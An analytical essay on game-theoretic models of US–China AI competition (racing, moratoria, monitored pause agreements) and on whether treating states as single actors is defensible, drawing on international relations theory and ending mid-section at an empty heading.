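# Single-actor states or divided ones in strategic models of AI competition: what adding domestic actors changes

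## How models of the AI race treat states as single actors

Strategic models of AI competition are small mathematical descriptions of how rivals choose between building advanced AI fast and building it carefully. Economists, philosophers and defence analysts use them to work out when countries will race, when they will hold back, and when an agreement between them could last. The rivals are usually two countries, often the United States and China, and the models treat each as one decision-maker with one consistent set of goals. Such models are called single-actor, or unitary.

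In real countries, unlike in these models, presidents face elections, legislatures can refuse treaties, and private companies run most of the leading AI laboratories. Domestic actors are people and bodies inside a state that have their own goals. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much a theory loses by leaving them out. Structural theorists hold that the distribution of power among states explains the main patterns of state behaviour, whoever governs. Liberal theorists trace that behaviour to the preferences of domestic groups and the institutions that represent them.

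Writing down a model makes the dispute easier to settle. The single-actor version gives a baseline prediction, and anyone who adds a parliament or a company can check whether that prediction changes. Recent work on AI supplies such baselines for racing, restraint and agreement.

### The parts of a game

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two countries might each choose whether to develop AI at a careful or a hurried pace. Each country is a player. Its payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for it and reflects everything the country cares about, including wealth, security and the chance of disaster. A parameter is a number that the modeller sets and the players cannot choose, such as the probability that hurried development ends in catastrophe.

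An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If both countries race, and neither would do better by slowing down alone, the race is an equilibrium. Both may still prefer that neither had started. A game can have several equilibria, and the theory alone often gives no reason to expect one over another.

If a country does better by hurrying whatever its rival does, hurrying is its dominant choice. If the same is true of the rival, but each would prefer both going carefully to both hurrying, the two are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is for both to hurry. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed this game in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation.

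If hurrying is more dangerous, a country with a careful rival prefers to be careful too, but still hurries if the rival hurries. This is a trust game, also called a coordination game. It has two equilibria, mutual care and mutual hurry, and both countries prefer mutual care. A treaty that commits both countries to being careful needs enforcement in a prisoner's dilemma, because each gains by breaking it. In a trust game, each country will keep the treaty as long as it believes the other will.

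### Racing

Later authors build on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the largest difference between capability and safety finishes first, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended; otherwise there is a disaster. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 minus the level of enmity. At the highest enmity, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

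In one case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, there are two teams with full enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is one half. If both teams know both capabilities, the chance rises to two thirds (our arithmetic from the paper's formulas). Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that knowing how close a rival is can make a race more dangerous.

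*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models a race between countries instead of teams. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance. Two identical countries each choose once, simultaneously, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives up some risk mitigation. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A. The other can adopt the technology later and receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents the added danger of uncontrolled AI, misuse or war between great powers.

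If its rival keeps to the baseline pace, a country that accelerates raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), at a cost of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when the gain exceeds the cost and in a trust game when the cost is larger. In our own example, where A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 0.25 × 8 = 2, so the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust game when c rises above 2.

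| What the two countries do | Own payoff if c = 1 | Own payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 6 | 6 |
| Own country accelerates alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| Rival accelerates alone | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, a country does better by accelerating, whether its rival holds back (a payoff of 7 rather than 6) or accelerates (5 rather than 3). With a cost of 3, it does better to hold back if its rival does (6 rather than 5), but still does better to accelerate if its rival accelerates (3 rather than 1). Once the rival has accelerated, a country bears c whatever it does, so its choice affects only its odds of coming first, which accelerating improves. Mutual acceleration is therefore an equilibrium at every cost. This result depends on the assumption that acceleration by one country is enough to impose the full cost on both, which Abraham and colleagues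 list among the assumptions that future work could relax.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and each round without AGI brings an interim return from ordinary progress in AI. Both countries can keep the baseline pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other breaches it. This threat sustains restraint if AGI is unlikely enough in any given round and each country earns higher interim returns when both keep the baseline pace than when both accelerate. A country whose AI industry profits most from speed would not meet the second condition.

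Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models the United States and China as the two main actors. He begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeating the game intensifies the competition, as do sudden "wonder weapons" and the option of a preemptive strike. He finds conditions for cooperation only when he adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate.

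### Restraint

The usual objection to a moratorium, the strongest form of restraint, is that no country would find it in its own interest. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test that objection for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, but its algebra is short enough for a reader to check. Two of the paper's seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

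Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose between racing and pausing. Five quantities describe their situation.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap | The frontrunner's lead; 0 means parity |
| W | Winner's advantage | How much better it is to win safely than to lose safely, from 0 to 1 |
| C | Loss-of-control cost | The harm from an uncontrolled AI system, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 |
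| σ | Technological uncertainty | How loosely the lead determines who wins |
| s | Safety level | The probability that the winner's system stays under control: 1 for a state that pauses, 0.85 for one that races |

Each state chooses its safety level; the other four quantities are parameters. The value of 0.85 means that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, but warn that such surveys are very uncertain. A state receives 1 for a safe win and 1 − W for a safe loss, and both states receive −C in a catastrophe. Because C can be 2, 10 or 1,000, the model can represent a catastrophe worse than defeat by the bitterest enemy, which Armstrong and colleagues' model could not.

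If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the lead Δ is zero and approaches 1 as the lead grows. A state that races while its rival pauses gets a speed boost B = (1 − s)/σ, which multiplies its odds of winning by exp(B).

From these pieces Roussel and colleagues derive, for each state, two values of C at which it switches from racing to pausing. Write L for the probability that the state loses when both make the same choice. The state pauses against a pausing rival if

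C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × [1 − exp(−B)] × L − 1,

and it pauses even against a racing rival if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × [exp(B) − 1] × L − 1.

The frontrunner has a small L and the laggard a large one, so the two formulas give four thresholds. Their position relative to C sorts the possible situations into four worlds:

- In Safe Harmony the only equilibrium is a mutual pause, because C is so high that racing offers nothing worth the danger.
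- In Preemption the only equilibrium is a mutual race.
- Trust is the trust game described above: a mutual pause and a mutual race are both equilibria, and both states prefer the pause.
- In Subversion the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake a rival that has slowed down for safety's sake.

In the simplest case the rivals are equal, with Δ = 0, s = 0.85, σ = 0.1 and W = 1, so that losing safely is worth nothing. Here L is 0.5 and B is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. We calculated the thresholds from the published formulas. The first is (1/0.15) × (1 − 0.223) × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59, and the second is (0.85/0.15) × (4.482 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 = 8.86. Racing dominates while C is below 1.59, and pausing dominates once C is above 8.86. Between the two values, each side pauses only if the other does.

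The thresholds are far apart because a state's decision to race adds much more risk of catastrophe when its rival pauses than when its rival races. If both states pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win and there is no risk of catastrophe. A state that defects and races alone raises its chance of finishing first to 82 percent, but it also raises the risk of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent, so a moderate fear of losing control is enough to deter it. If both states race, the risk is 15 percent. A state that pauses alone lowers that risk only to 12.3 percent, because its rival is still racing and will probably win, while its own chance of finishing first falls from 50 to 18 percent. Pausing alone is therefore worthwhile only if C is enormous.

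The game is a prisoner's dilemma when C is below 1.59. Each side gets 0.5 if both pause and 0.425 − 0.15C if both race, so for any non-negative C, each would be better off with both pausing than with both racing.

Subversion cannot occur between equals. With a gap of 0.3 and the other values unchanged, the frontrunner pauses at every C, because it is likely to win without cutting corners and would lose the win if a catastrophe occurred. The laggard has a 5 percent chance of winning if it pauses and an 18 percent chance if it races, and it races until C reaches 3.93 (our calculation).

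The thresholds move a good deal with the parameters, as the same calculation for equal rivals shows:

| Parameter values | Pausing is the best reply to a pause above C = | Pausing is the best reply to a race above C = |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, s = 0.85 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1, s = 0.85 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2, s = 0.85 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, s = 0.95 | 2.93 | 5.16 |

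A smaller winner's advantage favours restraint, and so does more uncertainty, since cutting corners then gives less of an edge. In the last row, where racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15, C has to be almost twice as high before a mutual pause can hold, yet pausing alone becomes rational at a lower C. This is because s sets both the danger of racing and the speed gained by it, so a less reckless race is also slower.

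In the model, the probabilities of winning and losing add up to 1 even when both states pause, so one of them always builds superintelligence eventually. The moratorium only delays this, and the model assumes that the delay makes the eventual system perfectly safe. A pause that left some danger or lasted forever would need a different payoff. Because one state always succeeds, σ represents only luck in who gets there first, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

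In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country never slows down while its rival races, however bad it thinks a catastrophe would be, whereas in this model it does if it thinks the catastrophe would be bad enough, because pausing alone slightly lowers the chance of one. Since the two single-actor models already disagree on this point, anyone who claims that a domestic actor "makes unilateral restraint possible" has to say which model they are using as the baseline.

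### Agreement

Even if both countries want a pause, either may be able to cheat in secret. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out when a monitored pause can survive the temptation to cheat. Gan has in mind proposals such as one from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to halt frontier development in 2035 and restart it in 2040.

A leader and a follower, six months apart, have stopped research that makes AI more capable and continue their research on safety. At a review date each government chooses whether to keep pausing or to advance. Four payoffs describe the results for either country. (Gan denotes them by letters that Roussel and colleagues use for other things, so plain names serve better.)

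| Outcome for a country | Payoff in Gan's example |
|---|---|
| Breakout: it advances and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 2.5 |
| Contested race: both advance | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan builds these numbers from simpler ones. Survival is worth 1 to a country and strategic control of the technology is worth 4, and each side expects to get half of that control unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither country advances, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Developing the technology subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both cooperate by pausing, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and each gets 1.0.

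Monitoring lowers the payoff from cheating if it catches the cheat in time. Let m be the average number of findings per month that monitoring would produce about a secret programme, and let w be the response window, the number of months in which the other country can still respond. The probability of a timely finding is 1 − exp(−mw). A country that learns of a breakout restarts its own programme, because a contested race is worth 1.0 to it and waiting is worth only 0.6. The cheating country then gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

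Compliance is the better choice if m is at least 0.383/w. The number 0.383 measures the temptation to break out and is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0). With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least about 0.032, and at that level monitoring catches a cheat in time in only 32 percent of cases. This is enough to deter cheating because a 68 percent chance of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of 1.0 are together worth 2.5, the same as cooperating. Monitoring at this level removes the incentive to break out, but a state that tried anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

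Monitoring also lowers each country's payoff, by 27 times m in the example. Since each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, it will accept an m of at most 1.5/27, or 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

The longer the pause lasts, the less time the follower would need to catch the halted leader, even though neither country's visible lead changes. The follower's stock of computing power doubles every six months while its research is stopped, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two years. The catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

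The window for an agreement shrinks because computing power grows, and it shrinks in every variation Gan tries that has a window at all. The date it closes is much more sensitive to his assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the first day. Gan also replaces the risks he chose with those of the scenario behind his simulations, where a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. The leader would then rather wait than join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating until safety research has made a race more survivable. With these risks, an agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Gan also has to assume that being overtaken is itself a decisive loss, because in his simulation a leader that waited out the whole 36-month pause would still reach the final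 milestone first. A mutual race remains an equilibrium at any level of monitoring, so meeting his condition makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee it.

### Where a country decides as one

The players in Armstrong and colleagues' model are teams, and the mathematics is the same whether a team is a company, a laboratory or a nation. Abraham and colleagues summarise the model in terms of the strategic choices of countries. This reading is natural, but it adds the assumption that a country has a single set of goals, which a small research team is much more likely to have.

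Abraham and colleagues explicitly treat each country as a single actor in their own model. They leave out firms' choices and assume that governments set national priorities, that companies follow them, and that countries can always speed up by shifting resources away from risk mitigation. The single-actor assumption is also implicit in the payoffs. A, B and c each apply to a whole country, so the company that would earn much of A and the citizens who would bear much of c are treated as one party weighing A against c.

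Roussel and colleagues explicitly treat nations as rational actors. Among the limitations they list are "nested games" inside each country, such as an American governing party that wants to win the next presidential election and may prefer short-term policies to those that serve the nation in the long run. They warn that adding such features can make a model more opaque. But they already rely on domestic actors as evidence that the perceived C is rising, citing open letters from researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the founding of government safety institutes. Researchers, voters and officials do not share one estimate of C, and the model has no rule for combining their estimates into the number on which the state acts. Roussel and colleagues grant that public concern need not turn into policy, but they cite the executive order and the institutes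 as evidence that in this case it did.

In Gan's game, a single government acts for each country at every step. It accepts or refuses the monitoring terms, pays for them, and decides whether to cheat and whether to restart. A country joins if its national gain covers its share of the monitoring bill, and no domestic actor can block a deal that passes this test or push through one that fails it. Gan covers racing among domestic laboratories in a companion paper and states that the agreement game does not solve for the choices of laboratories and governments together. The game's four payoffs record only whether a country advanced, so they have no separate case for a laboratory that breaks the pause against its own government's wishes.

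## The case for single-actor states and the case against

Scholars treated each country as having one set of goals long before there were models of AI competition. The best-known defence of this assumption is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of modern structural theory. His *International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (1996) restates the argument. Waltz and his critics were thinking of war, alliances and trade, so applying their arguments to an AI race is an inference. The numerical examples that follow are our own.

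### Do similarly placed states act alike?

Waltz assumes that states are unitary actors that want only to survive. His theory explains how conditions outside a state push it towards some actions and away from others. Two states in similar positions should behave similarly even if one is a democracy and the other a dictatorship. His 1979 book gives two mechanisms for this, competition and socialisation. Through competition, states that provide badly for their own security suffer, and the rest copy whatever works. Through socialisation, states come to behave as others expect.

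If this is right, someone modelling an AI race can ignore who governs and focus on how far apart the rivals are and what the technology does for whoever gets it first.

The single-actor assumption comes partly from economics. In a perfectly competitive market, as Waltz describes it, every firm faces the same situation and must maximise profit or fail, so economists don't need a theory of the individual firm. But E. H. Chamberlin and Joan Robinson showed in 1933 that this does not hold in a market with only a few large firms, which have enough freedom of action that economists can't predict what each will do from the market alone. Waltz says his theory draws on markets of this second kind. A race between the United States and China has only two competitors, so by his own reasoning what happens inside each country ought to matter a good deal.

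Competition also needs time to shape how states behave. The 1979 book notes that few states die, while many firms do. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI arrives only once, so the losing country has no second race in which to copy the winner. A structural theorist can reply that the American and Chinese governments learned how to compete through decades of military rivalry before AI. That is plausible, but the prediction then depends on what each government learned, and the two may have learned different things.

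Anarchy, in this literature, means only that no world government exists to enforce rules. In *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations* (1998), James Fearon objects that anarchy alone does not make states value survival, so the theorist has to add that assumption. The liberal theorist Andrew Moravcsik, in *Taking Preferences Seriously* (1997), challenges the assumption with evidence that states quite often knowingly surrender sovereignty or compromise their security. According to Rose's *Neoclassical Realism and Theories of Foreign Policy* (1998), Robert Powell questioned whether a theory of the international system can stand alone, since it must include substantial assumptions about what states want.

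The thresholds in Roussel and colleagues' model support Fearon's argument. The states are always in anarchy, since nobody can force either one to pause, but their choices change with the payoffs. If the winner's advantage W is 0, both formulas give a threshold of −1, and each state pauses whatever the loss-of-control cost C. If W is 1, C is 1 and the rivals are equal, both race.

Waltz openly assumes that states want to survive, and a defender can add that a state indifferent to survival would not last long. This is a reasonable answer for war, but in an AI race the wish to survive does not determine what a state should do. It gives a government reason to race if it fears a rival with superintelligence, or to stop if it fears losing control of its own system. Roussel and colleagues define a state's self-interest more loosely, as mainly survival, prosperity or position in the international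 system. W and C then have to decide how to weigh these against each other.

Fellow realists also criticise Waltz. In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer interprets him as assuming that states often behave recklessly, and argues that such states would make the world more competitive than Waltz's theory describes. He concludes that the theory is most valuable as an account of how the world should work. Game theorists usually assume that players calculate well. If Mearsheimer reads Waltz correctly, AI modellers cannot cite Waltz to support that assumption and have to defend it themselves.

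### Patterns and particular moves

Colin Elman asked why structural theory could not explain both international politics and foreign policy. Waltz replied that a theory of international politics, such as his, explains why similarly placed states behave alike, while a theory of foreign policy would explain why they behave differently. He thought his theory would fail at the second task, and he never claimed that it could predict one country's next decision.

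Waltz accepts that predicting a particular decision takes a great deal of information about the country, including its domestic politics, but he denies that this information belongs in the theory: "Much is included in an analysis; little is included in a theory." Elman had discussed adding a few domestic variables to improve the predictions. Waltz objects that a theory is more than a collection of variables. Whoever adds one has to show how it works together with the rest, and in his view nobody had done so. He says that the test of success is explanatory power, not parsimony, so it is a mistake to cite him for the view that simpler theories are better.

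Waltz also concedes that structural theory can explain a state's behaviour only when external pressures dominate its internal disposition, which he says rarely happens.

Models of the AI race look like theories in his sense, since they have few parts and ignore most facts about the countries. But people use them to answer foreign policy questions, such as whether the United States should pause if China does. Gan even dates the end of a workable agreement to month 18.9. There are only two states and one race, so the peculiarities of individual governments can't average out over many cases.

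Modellers can answer that their results are conditional. Abraham and colleagues present their model as a way to compare strategies and find policy levers, and leave the reader to judge whether the first-mover advantage exceeds the risk. This answer is fair, and it fits Waltz's distinction between theory and analysis. But because the results are conditional, anyone who uses the model to advise a government has to add domestic politics back before reaching a conclusion.

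Many scholars ignored Waltz's warning. In *Analyticism*, Jackson lists those who added leaders' perceptions, domestic politics and particular incentives to Waltz's spare account to predict what individual states would do. One group became known as neoclassical realists. Rose describes their position as holding that a country's relative material power is the main explanation for how ambitious its foreign policy is, but that power affects policy only through leaders' perceptions and the structure of the state.

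Rose cites Fareed Zakaria's historical finding that American statesmen's sense of their country's power changed suddenly, after crises and wars, instead of following the statistics. Something similar could happen in AI if a government ignored the capability gap for years and then overreacted to a single product launch. The players in Roussel and colleagues' model, however, know the gap exactly from the start.

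### Folding domestic politics into a state's preferences

A defender of single-actor models can grant that domestic politics matters and still leave it out of the game. If voters, companies and parties affect the race only by changing what the state wants, the modeller can include their influence in the state's payoffs and treat the state as one player.

Moravcsik would accept part of this. In his version of liberal theory, the basic actors are individuals and private groups with their own interests. The state is a representative institution that coalitions of these groups capture and recapture. Every government represents some people more fully than others, and at the extreme it may represent a single tyrant. A state's actions then depend on its own preferences and those of the other states it deals with.

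He defines preferences narrowly, as a ranking of final outcomes that does not depend on what other states do. A state has these preferences before it chooses a strategy. If a country raises military spending because its rival has done so, only its strategy has changed, but if it does so because a new ruling elite wants more territory, its preferences have changed.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, W and C describe preferences, while racing and pausing are strategies. The same formulas can therefore represent a change that begins at home and a change in the balance of capability:

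| Situation (W = 1, σ = 0.1, s = 0.85) | C | Capability gap | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0 | Both pause, or both race |
| Public fear of AI rises in both countries | 10 | 0 | Both pause |
| One country pulls ahead | 3 | 0.3 | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races |

Structural theorists and liberals could both use this table, but they disagree about which row deserves attention first. Waltz objected in 1979 that results in world politics seldom match what the actors intended, so nobody can generalise from intentions. He called theories that try to do so "reductionist". Moravcsik answers that liberal theory also includes constraints. Each state faces the other states' preferences, which it cannot control, so it may get an outcome it did not want. Those preferences also determine which game the states are in, since their aims may be compatible, directly opposed,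 or mixed as in a prisoner's dilemma. He therefore wants to reverse the usual order, in which analysts start from the international system and use domestic politics to explain whatever remains.

The two camps share some assumptions. Moravcsik (2022) notes that liberals, like almost all other theorists of international relations, assume an anarchic world, and that they too assume states act purposefully.

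Moravcsik also argues that capability predicts outcomes poorly when one side cares more than the other. His examples include the Boer War, Vietnam and Afghanistan, where in his view the strength of the weaker side's preferences shifted the outcome in its favour. These wars are not direct evidence about AI, but they suggest a question about the capability gap in Roussel and colleagues' model, which combines computing power, research progress and GDP. A government might control all three and still be unwilling, or politically unable, to use them in a race.

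Liberal theorists can still use single-actor models. Moravcsik says that states act as one in many traditional areas of foreign policy, while in other areas executives, courts, central banks and regulators conduct partly independent policies on behalf of different interests. He adds that formal theorists have worked out conditions under which a divided state behaves as if it were unitary.

Folding domestic actors into a single state can work without any loss. Suppose a government gives equal weight to its citizens, who put C at 10, and to an AI company, which puts it at 1, and the two groups agree on everything else. C enters each payoff only through its product with the probability of catastrophe, so the average of the two groups' payoffs is exactly the payoff of a single state with a C of 5.5.

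It is almost as easy to construct an example where the single-actor assumption fails. Roussel and colleagues suggest that future models could add a third policy, careful development, in which a state keeps developing AI but pays more attention to safety. A legislature choosing among the three policies might have three equal blocs and decide by majority vote. The first bloc prefers racing, then careful development, then a pause. The second prefers careful development, then a pause, then racing. The third prefers a pause, then racing, then careful development, because it thinks careful development would lose the race without removing the danger.

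Racing beats careful development by two blocs to one, careful development beats a pause, and a pause beats racing. No set of payoffs can describe what this state wants, because each policy would need a higher payoff than the one it beats, which is impossible in a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet described such voting cycles in the eighteenth century. The present model has only two policies, so a cycle cannot arise in it.

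Helen Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) makes the more serious challenge to treating a state as a single actor. She argues that in most states several actors with different preferences share power, an arrangement she calls polyarchy, and that this affects whether countries cooperate and on what terms. For example, a president may want an agreement that the legislature will not approve. In her account, governments often fail to cooperate more because of who gains and loses at home than because they fear foreigners will cheat. Her evidence comes from economic and political agreements between states and does not cover AI.

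Moravcsik is mainly concerned with what the state wants, and Milner with whose consent is needed. A modeller can give a single actor the president's payoffs or the legislature's, but the requirement that both consent is a rule of the game rather than a payoff. A defender of the single-actor model will look for a third set of payoffs that would make one actor behave as the two do together. Such payoffs sometimes exist, but finding out requires working through the particular case.

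### The charge against domestic models

Thomas Oatley's *The Reductionist Gamble* (2011) made the opposite complaint about open economy politics, a leading American approach to international political economy. Scholars who use this approach explain a country's trade and financial policies by the interests of domestic groups and the institutions that combine them. Oatley objected that they usually study domestic politics in isolation from the world economy. They gamble that international forces would not change the result, and when they are wrong, they attribute international effects to domestic causes.

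The same mistake would be easy to make about AI. Suppose American companies lobby for looser safety rules, a Chinese laboratory releases an impressive model, and Congress then loosens the rules. The lobbying may have worked, but the Chinese release may also have frightened legislators directly and prompted much of the lobbying. Someone who studied only Congress would credit the lobbying, and more detail about Congress would not help them tell these explanations apart.

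Stephen Chaudoin, Helen Milner and Xun Pang replied in *International Systems and Domestic Politics* (2015). They accept that the international system and domestic politics affect each other, but see no need to drop either from the analysis. The same international change may affect democracies and dictatorships differently, and researchers can estimate the difference with existing statistical methods.

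This is a good answer for trade policy, where researchers can compare many countries over many years. It helps less with AI, because only two countries lead the race and no such race has finished yet. Modellers have to address Oatley's objection within the game. If they add an American legislature, they must let China respond to what the legislature does, and let the legislature take that response into account. Modellers who add domestic detail but keep the rival's behaviour fixed would make the error Oatley described.

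### What simplicity buys

The practical argument for single-actor models is that people can solve them. Roussel and colleagues could derive short formulas because their game has only two players with two choices each. Adding a legislature and three AI companies to each country would bring the total to ten players. Most likely nobody would find a formula, and a computer simulation would produce results that were harder to understand and trust.

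The biologist Richard Levins gave the classic account of this trade-off in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He argued that modellers cannot maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. Biologists who studied particular fisheries gave up generality. Those who came from physics tended to give up realism and hope that their equations were close enough. Levins preferred to give up precision and settle for results about whether a quantity rises or falls.

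The AI models give up realism. They apply to any two rivals and produce exact numbers, but those numbers are exact only within the models. Nobody can measure C, so nobody can say whether it is above or below a threshold of 8.86. The finding that a smaller advantage for the winner favours restraint is less exact but much more useful.

Levins also proposed building several models of the same thing with different simplifications and trusting the results on which they agree. In his phrase, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." In the models by Abraham and colleagues and by Roussel and colleagues, restraint becomes easier when winning matters less. The models differ on whether a country would ever pause while its rival raced, so that result probably depends on how each team simplified. But both treat the state as one player, so they are not independent on this point, and testing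 whether the assumption is harmless requires a model without it.

Milton Friedman offered a bolder defence in his essay *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). He argued that a theory should be judged by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An expert billiard player plays as if he had worked out the equations of motion, although he has not. By the same reasoning, a country might act as if it had a single mind.

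Friedman's defence doesn't yet work for models of the AI race, because they have no record of successful predictions to set against their unrealistic assumptions. Anyone can watch a billiard player take a thousand shots, but no country has yet built superintelligence or signed a treaty to stop building it. Until the models have such a record, readers can only judge the assumptions directly, which Friedman hoped to avoid.

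Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba are more cautious about simplicity in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), a widely used textbook on research methods. They favour explaining as much as possible with as little as possible, but they regard a preference for simple theories as a judgement that the world is simple. They recommend a simple theory only when researchers have reason to believe their subject is simple. Otherwise, they think the theory should be as complicated as the evidence suggests.

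On this view, a modeller who treats states as unitary needs evidence that countries make AI policy roughly as a single decision-maker would. Abraham and colleagues, in their own introduction, cite contrary evidence from earlier RAND work on overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with their own incentives.

Liberals also dispute that only single-actor theories are simple. Moravcsik claims that his three assumptions cover liberal and illiberal states, war and trade, and both the policies of individual states and the outcomes of their interactions. The assumptions do apply that widely, but he concedes that they are thin. They do not define a single model until someone specifies where preferences come from, and he offers three answers, based on ideas, commerce and political representation. Most of the modelling therefore has to be done separately for each application.

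### Why AI modellers keep their models small

AI modellers' reasons for keeping their models simple are closer to Levins's than to Waltz's. Roussel and colleagues say that game theorists must trade realism against simplicity and need to understand what each factor in a model does. They call their variables a minimal set for studying a moratorium. They argue that added complications could deepen the analysis but might also narrow the range of situations the model applies to.

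They defend some of their simplifications individually. The model gives governments a binary choice because, they argue, governments actually decide that way. They limit the race to two states because computing infrastructure and talent are so concentrated. That is a sound reason to leave out a third country but a poor one to leave out companies, since private firms hold most of that infrastructure and employ most of that talent in the United States. The same concentration suggests that a handful of firms may matter.

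Abraham and colleagues want to give policymakers who disagree about whether to speed up AI development some common ground. They offer a "mathematically neutral model" with only a few parameters, which is meant to help users separate the dangers of the technology itself from the dangers created by incentives, which international coordination might reduce. This is a sensible aim, and the model compares the benefits and drawbacks of speed clearly enough to serve it.

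The word "neutral" is harder to accept. The first sentence of the RAND report describes technology companies racing to develop AGI, but in its model the racers are two countries. The choice of players limits the remedies that can appear in the results. When the only players are countries, the natural remedies are shared assessments of risk and ways for each country to verify what the other is doing. A law that made companies pay for the harm their systems cause could enter the model only as a change in a country's payoff. Someone who thinks the main problem lies with companies will not find the model neutral.

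Both teams list missing domestic actors among their limitations, but they mean different actors. Roussel and colleagues mention a governing party concerned with elections. This would affect what the decision-maker wants, so a single-actor model might still represent it through the payoffs. Abraham and colleagues mention private firms as additional players in the race, which would put more than one decision-maker inside a country.

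Neither team predicts how adding domestic actors would change its results. Roussel and colleagues do guess at the effects of relaxing some of their other simplifications. They suggest that more competing states would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain, and that more uncertainty about who is ahead would probably make it easier.

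## How to tell a changed prediction from an added parameter

People who argue about how much domestic politics matters often mean different things by "matters". Fearon's 1998 article identifies two pairs of definitions. Each pair defines a systemic explanation, based on relations between states, and a contrasting domestic explanation.

### Two meanings of "matters"

Under one pair of definitions, a systemic explanation treats every state as a unitary, rational actor that considers what other states are likely to do. Domestic politics matters only if struggles inside a state make its foreign policy worse than some standard, such as the policy a unitary state would have chosen. We call this second definition the shortfall definition.

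The other pair defines "systemic" more strictly, letting states differ only in their power. Under what this report calls the difference definition, domestic politics matters whenever any other difference, in institutions, economies, cultures or leaders' goals, helps to explain why two states act differently.

The two definitions can give opposite answers about the same race. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the rivals are equally powerful and the winner's advantage W is 1, a state always races when its loss-of-control cost C is below 1.59 and always pauses when C is above 8.86. Suppose the people of one country put C at 10, those of the other put it at 1, and each government does what its people want. The first country pauses and the second races. Under the difference definition, domestic politics explains the whole difference in policy, because the countries are equally powerful. Under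 the shortfall definition, it explains none of it, because each country gets the policy it wants.

Now suppose that both countries put C at 10, but both have presidents who race because it will help them win the next election. Domestic politics has done great harm under the shortfall definition, but it has no role under the difference definition because there is no difference between the countries to explain.

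The choice of definition also determines which theories count as domestic. Moravcsik's states act purposefully on preferences that come from society, so his theory is domestic under the difference definition but can be systemic under the other. Waltz's theory is systemic under both. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, had already called it fruitless to debate whether domestic politics determines international relations or the reverse. His answer was "Both, sometimes", and he found the questions of when and how more interesting.

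### The trouble with a standard

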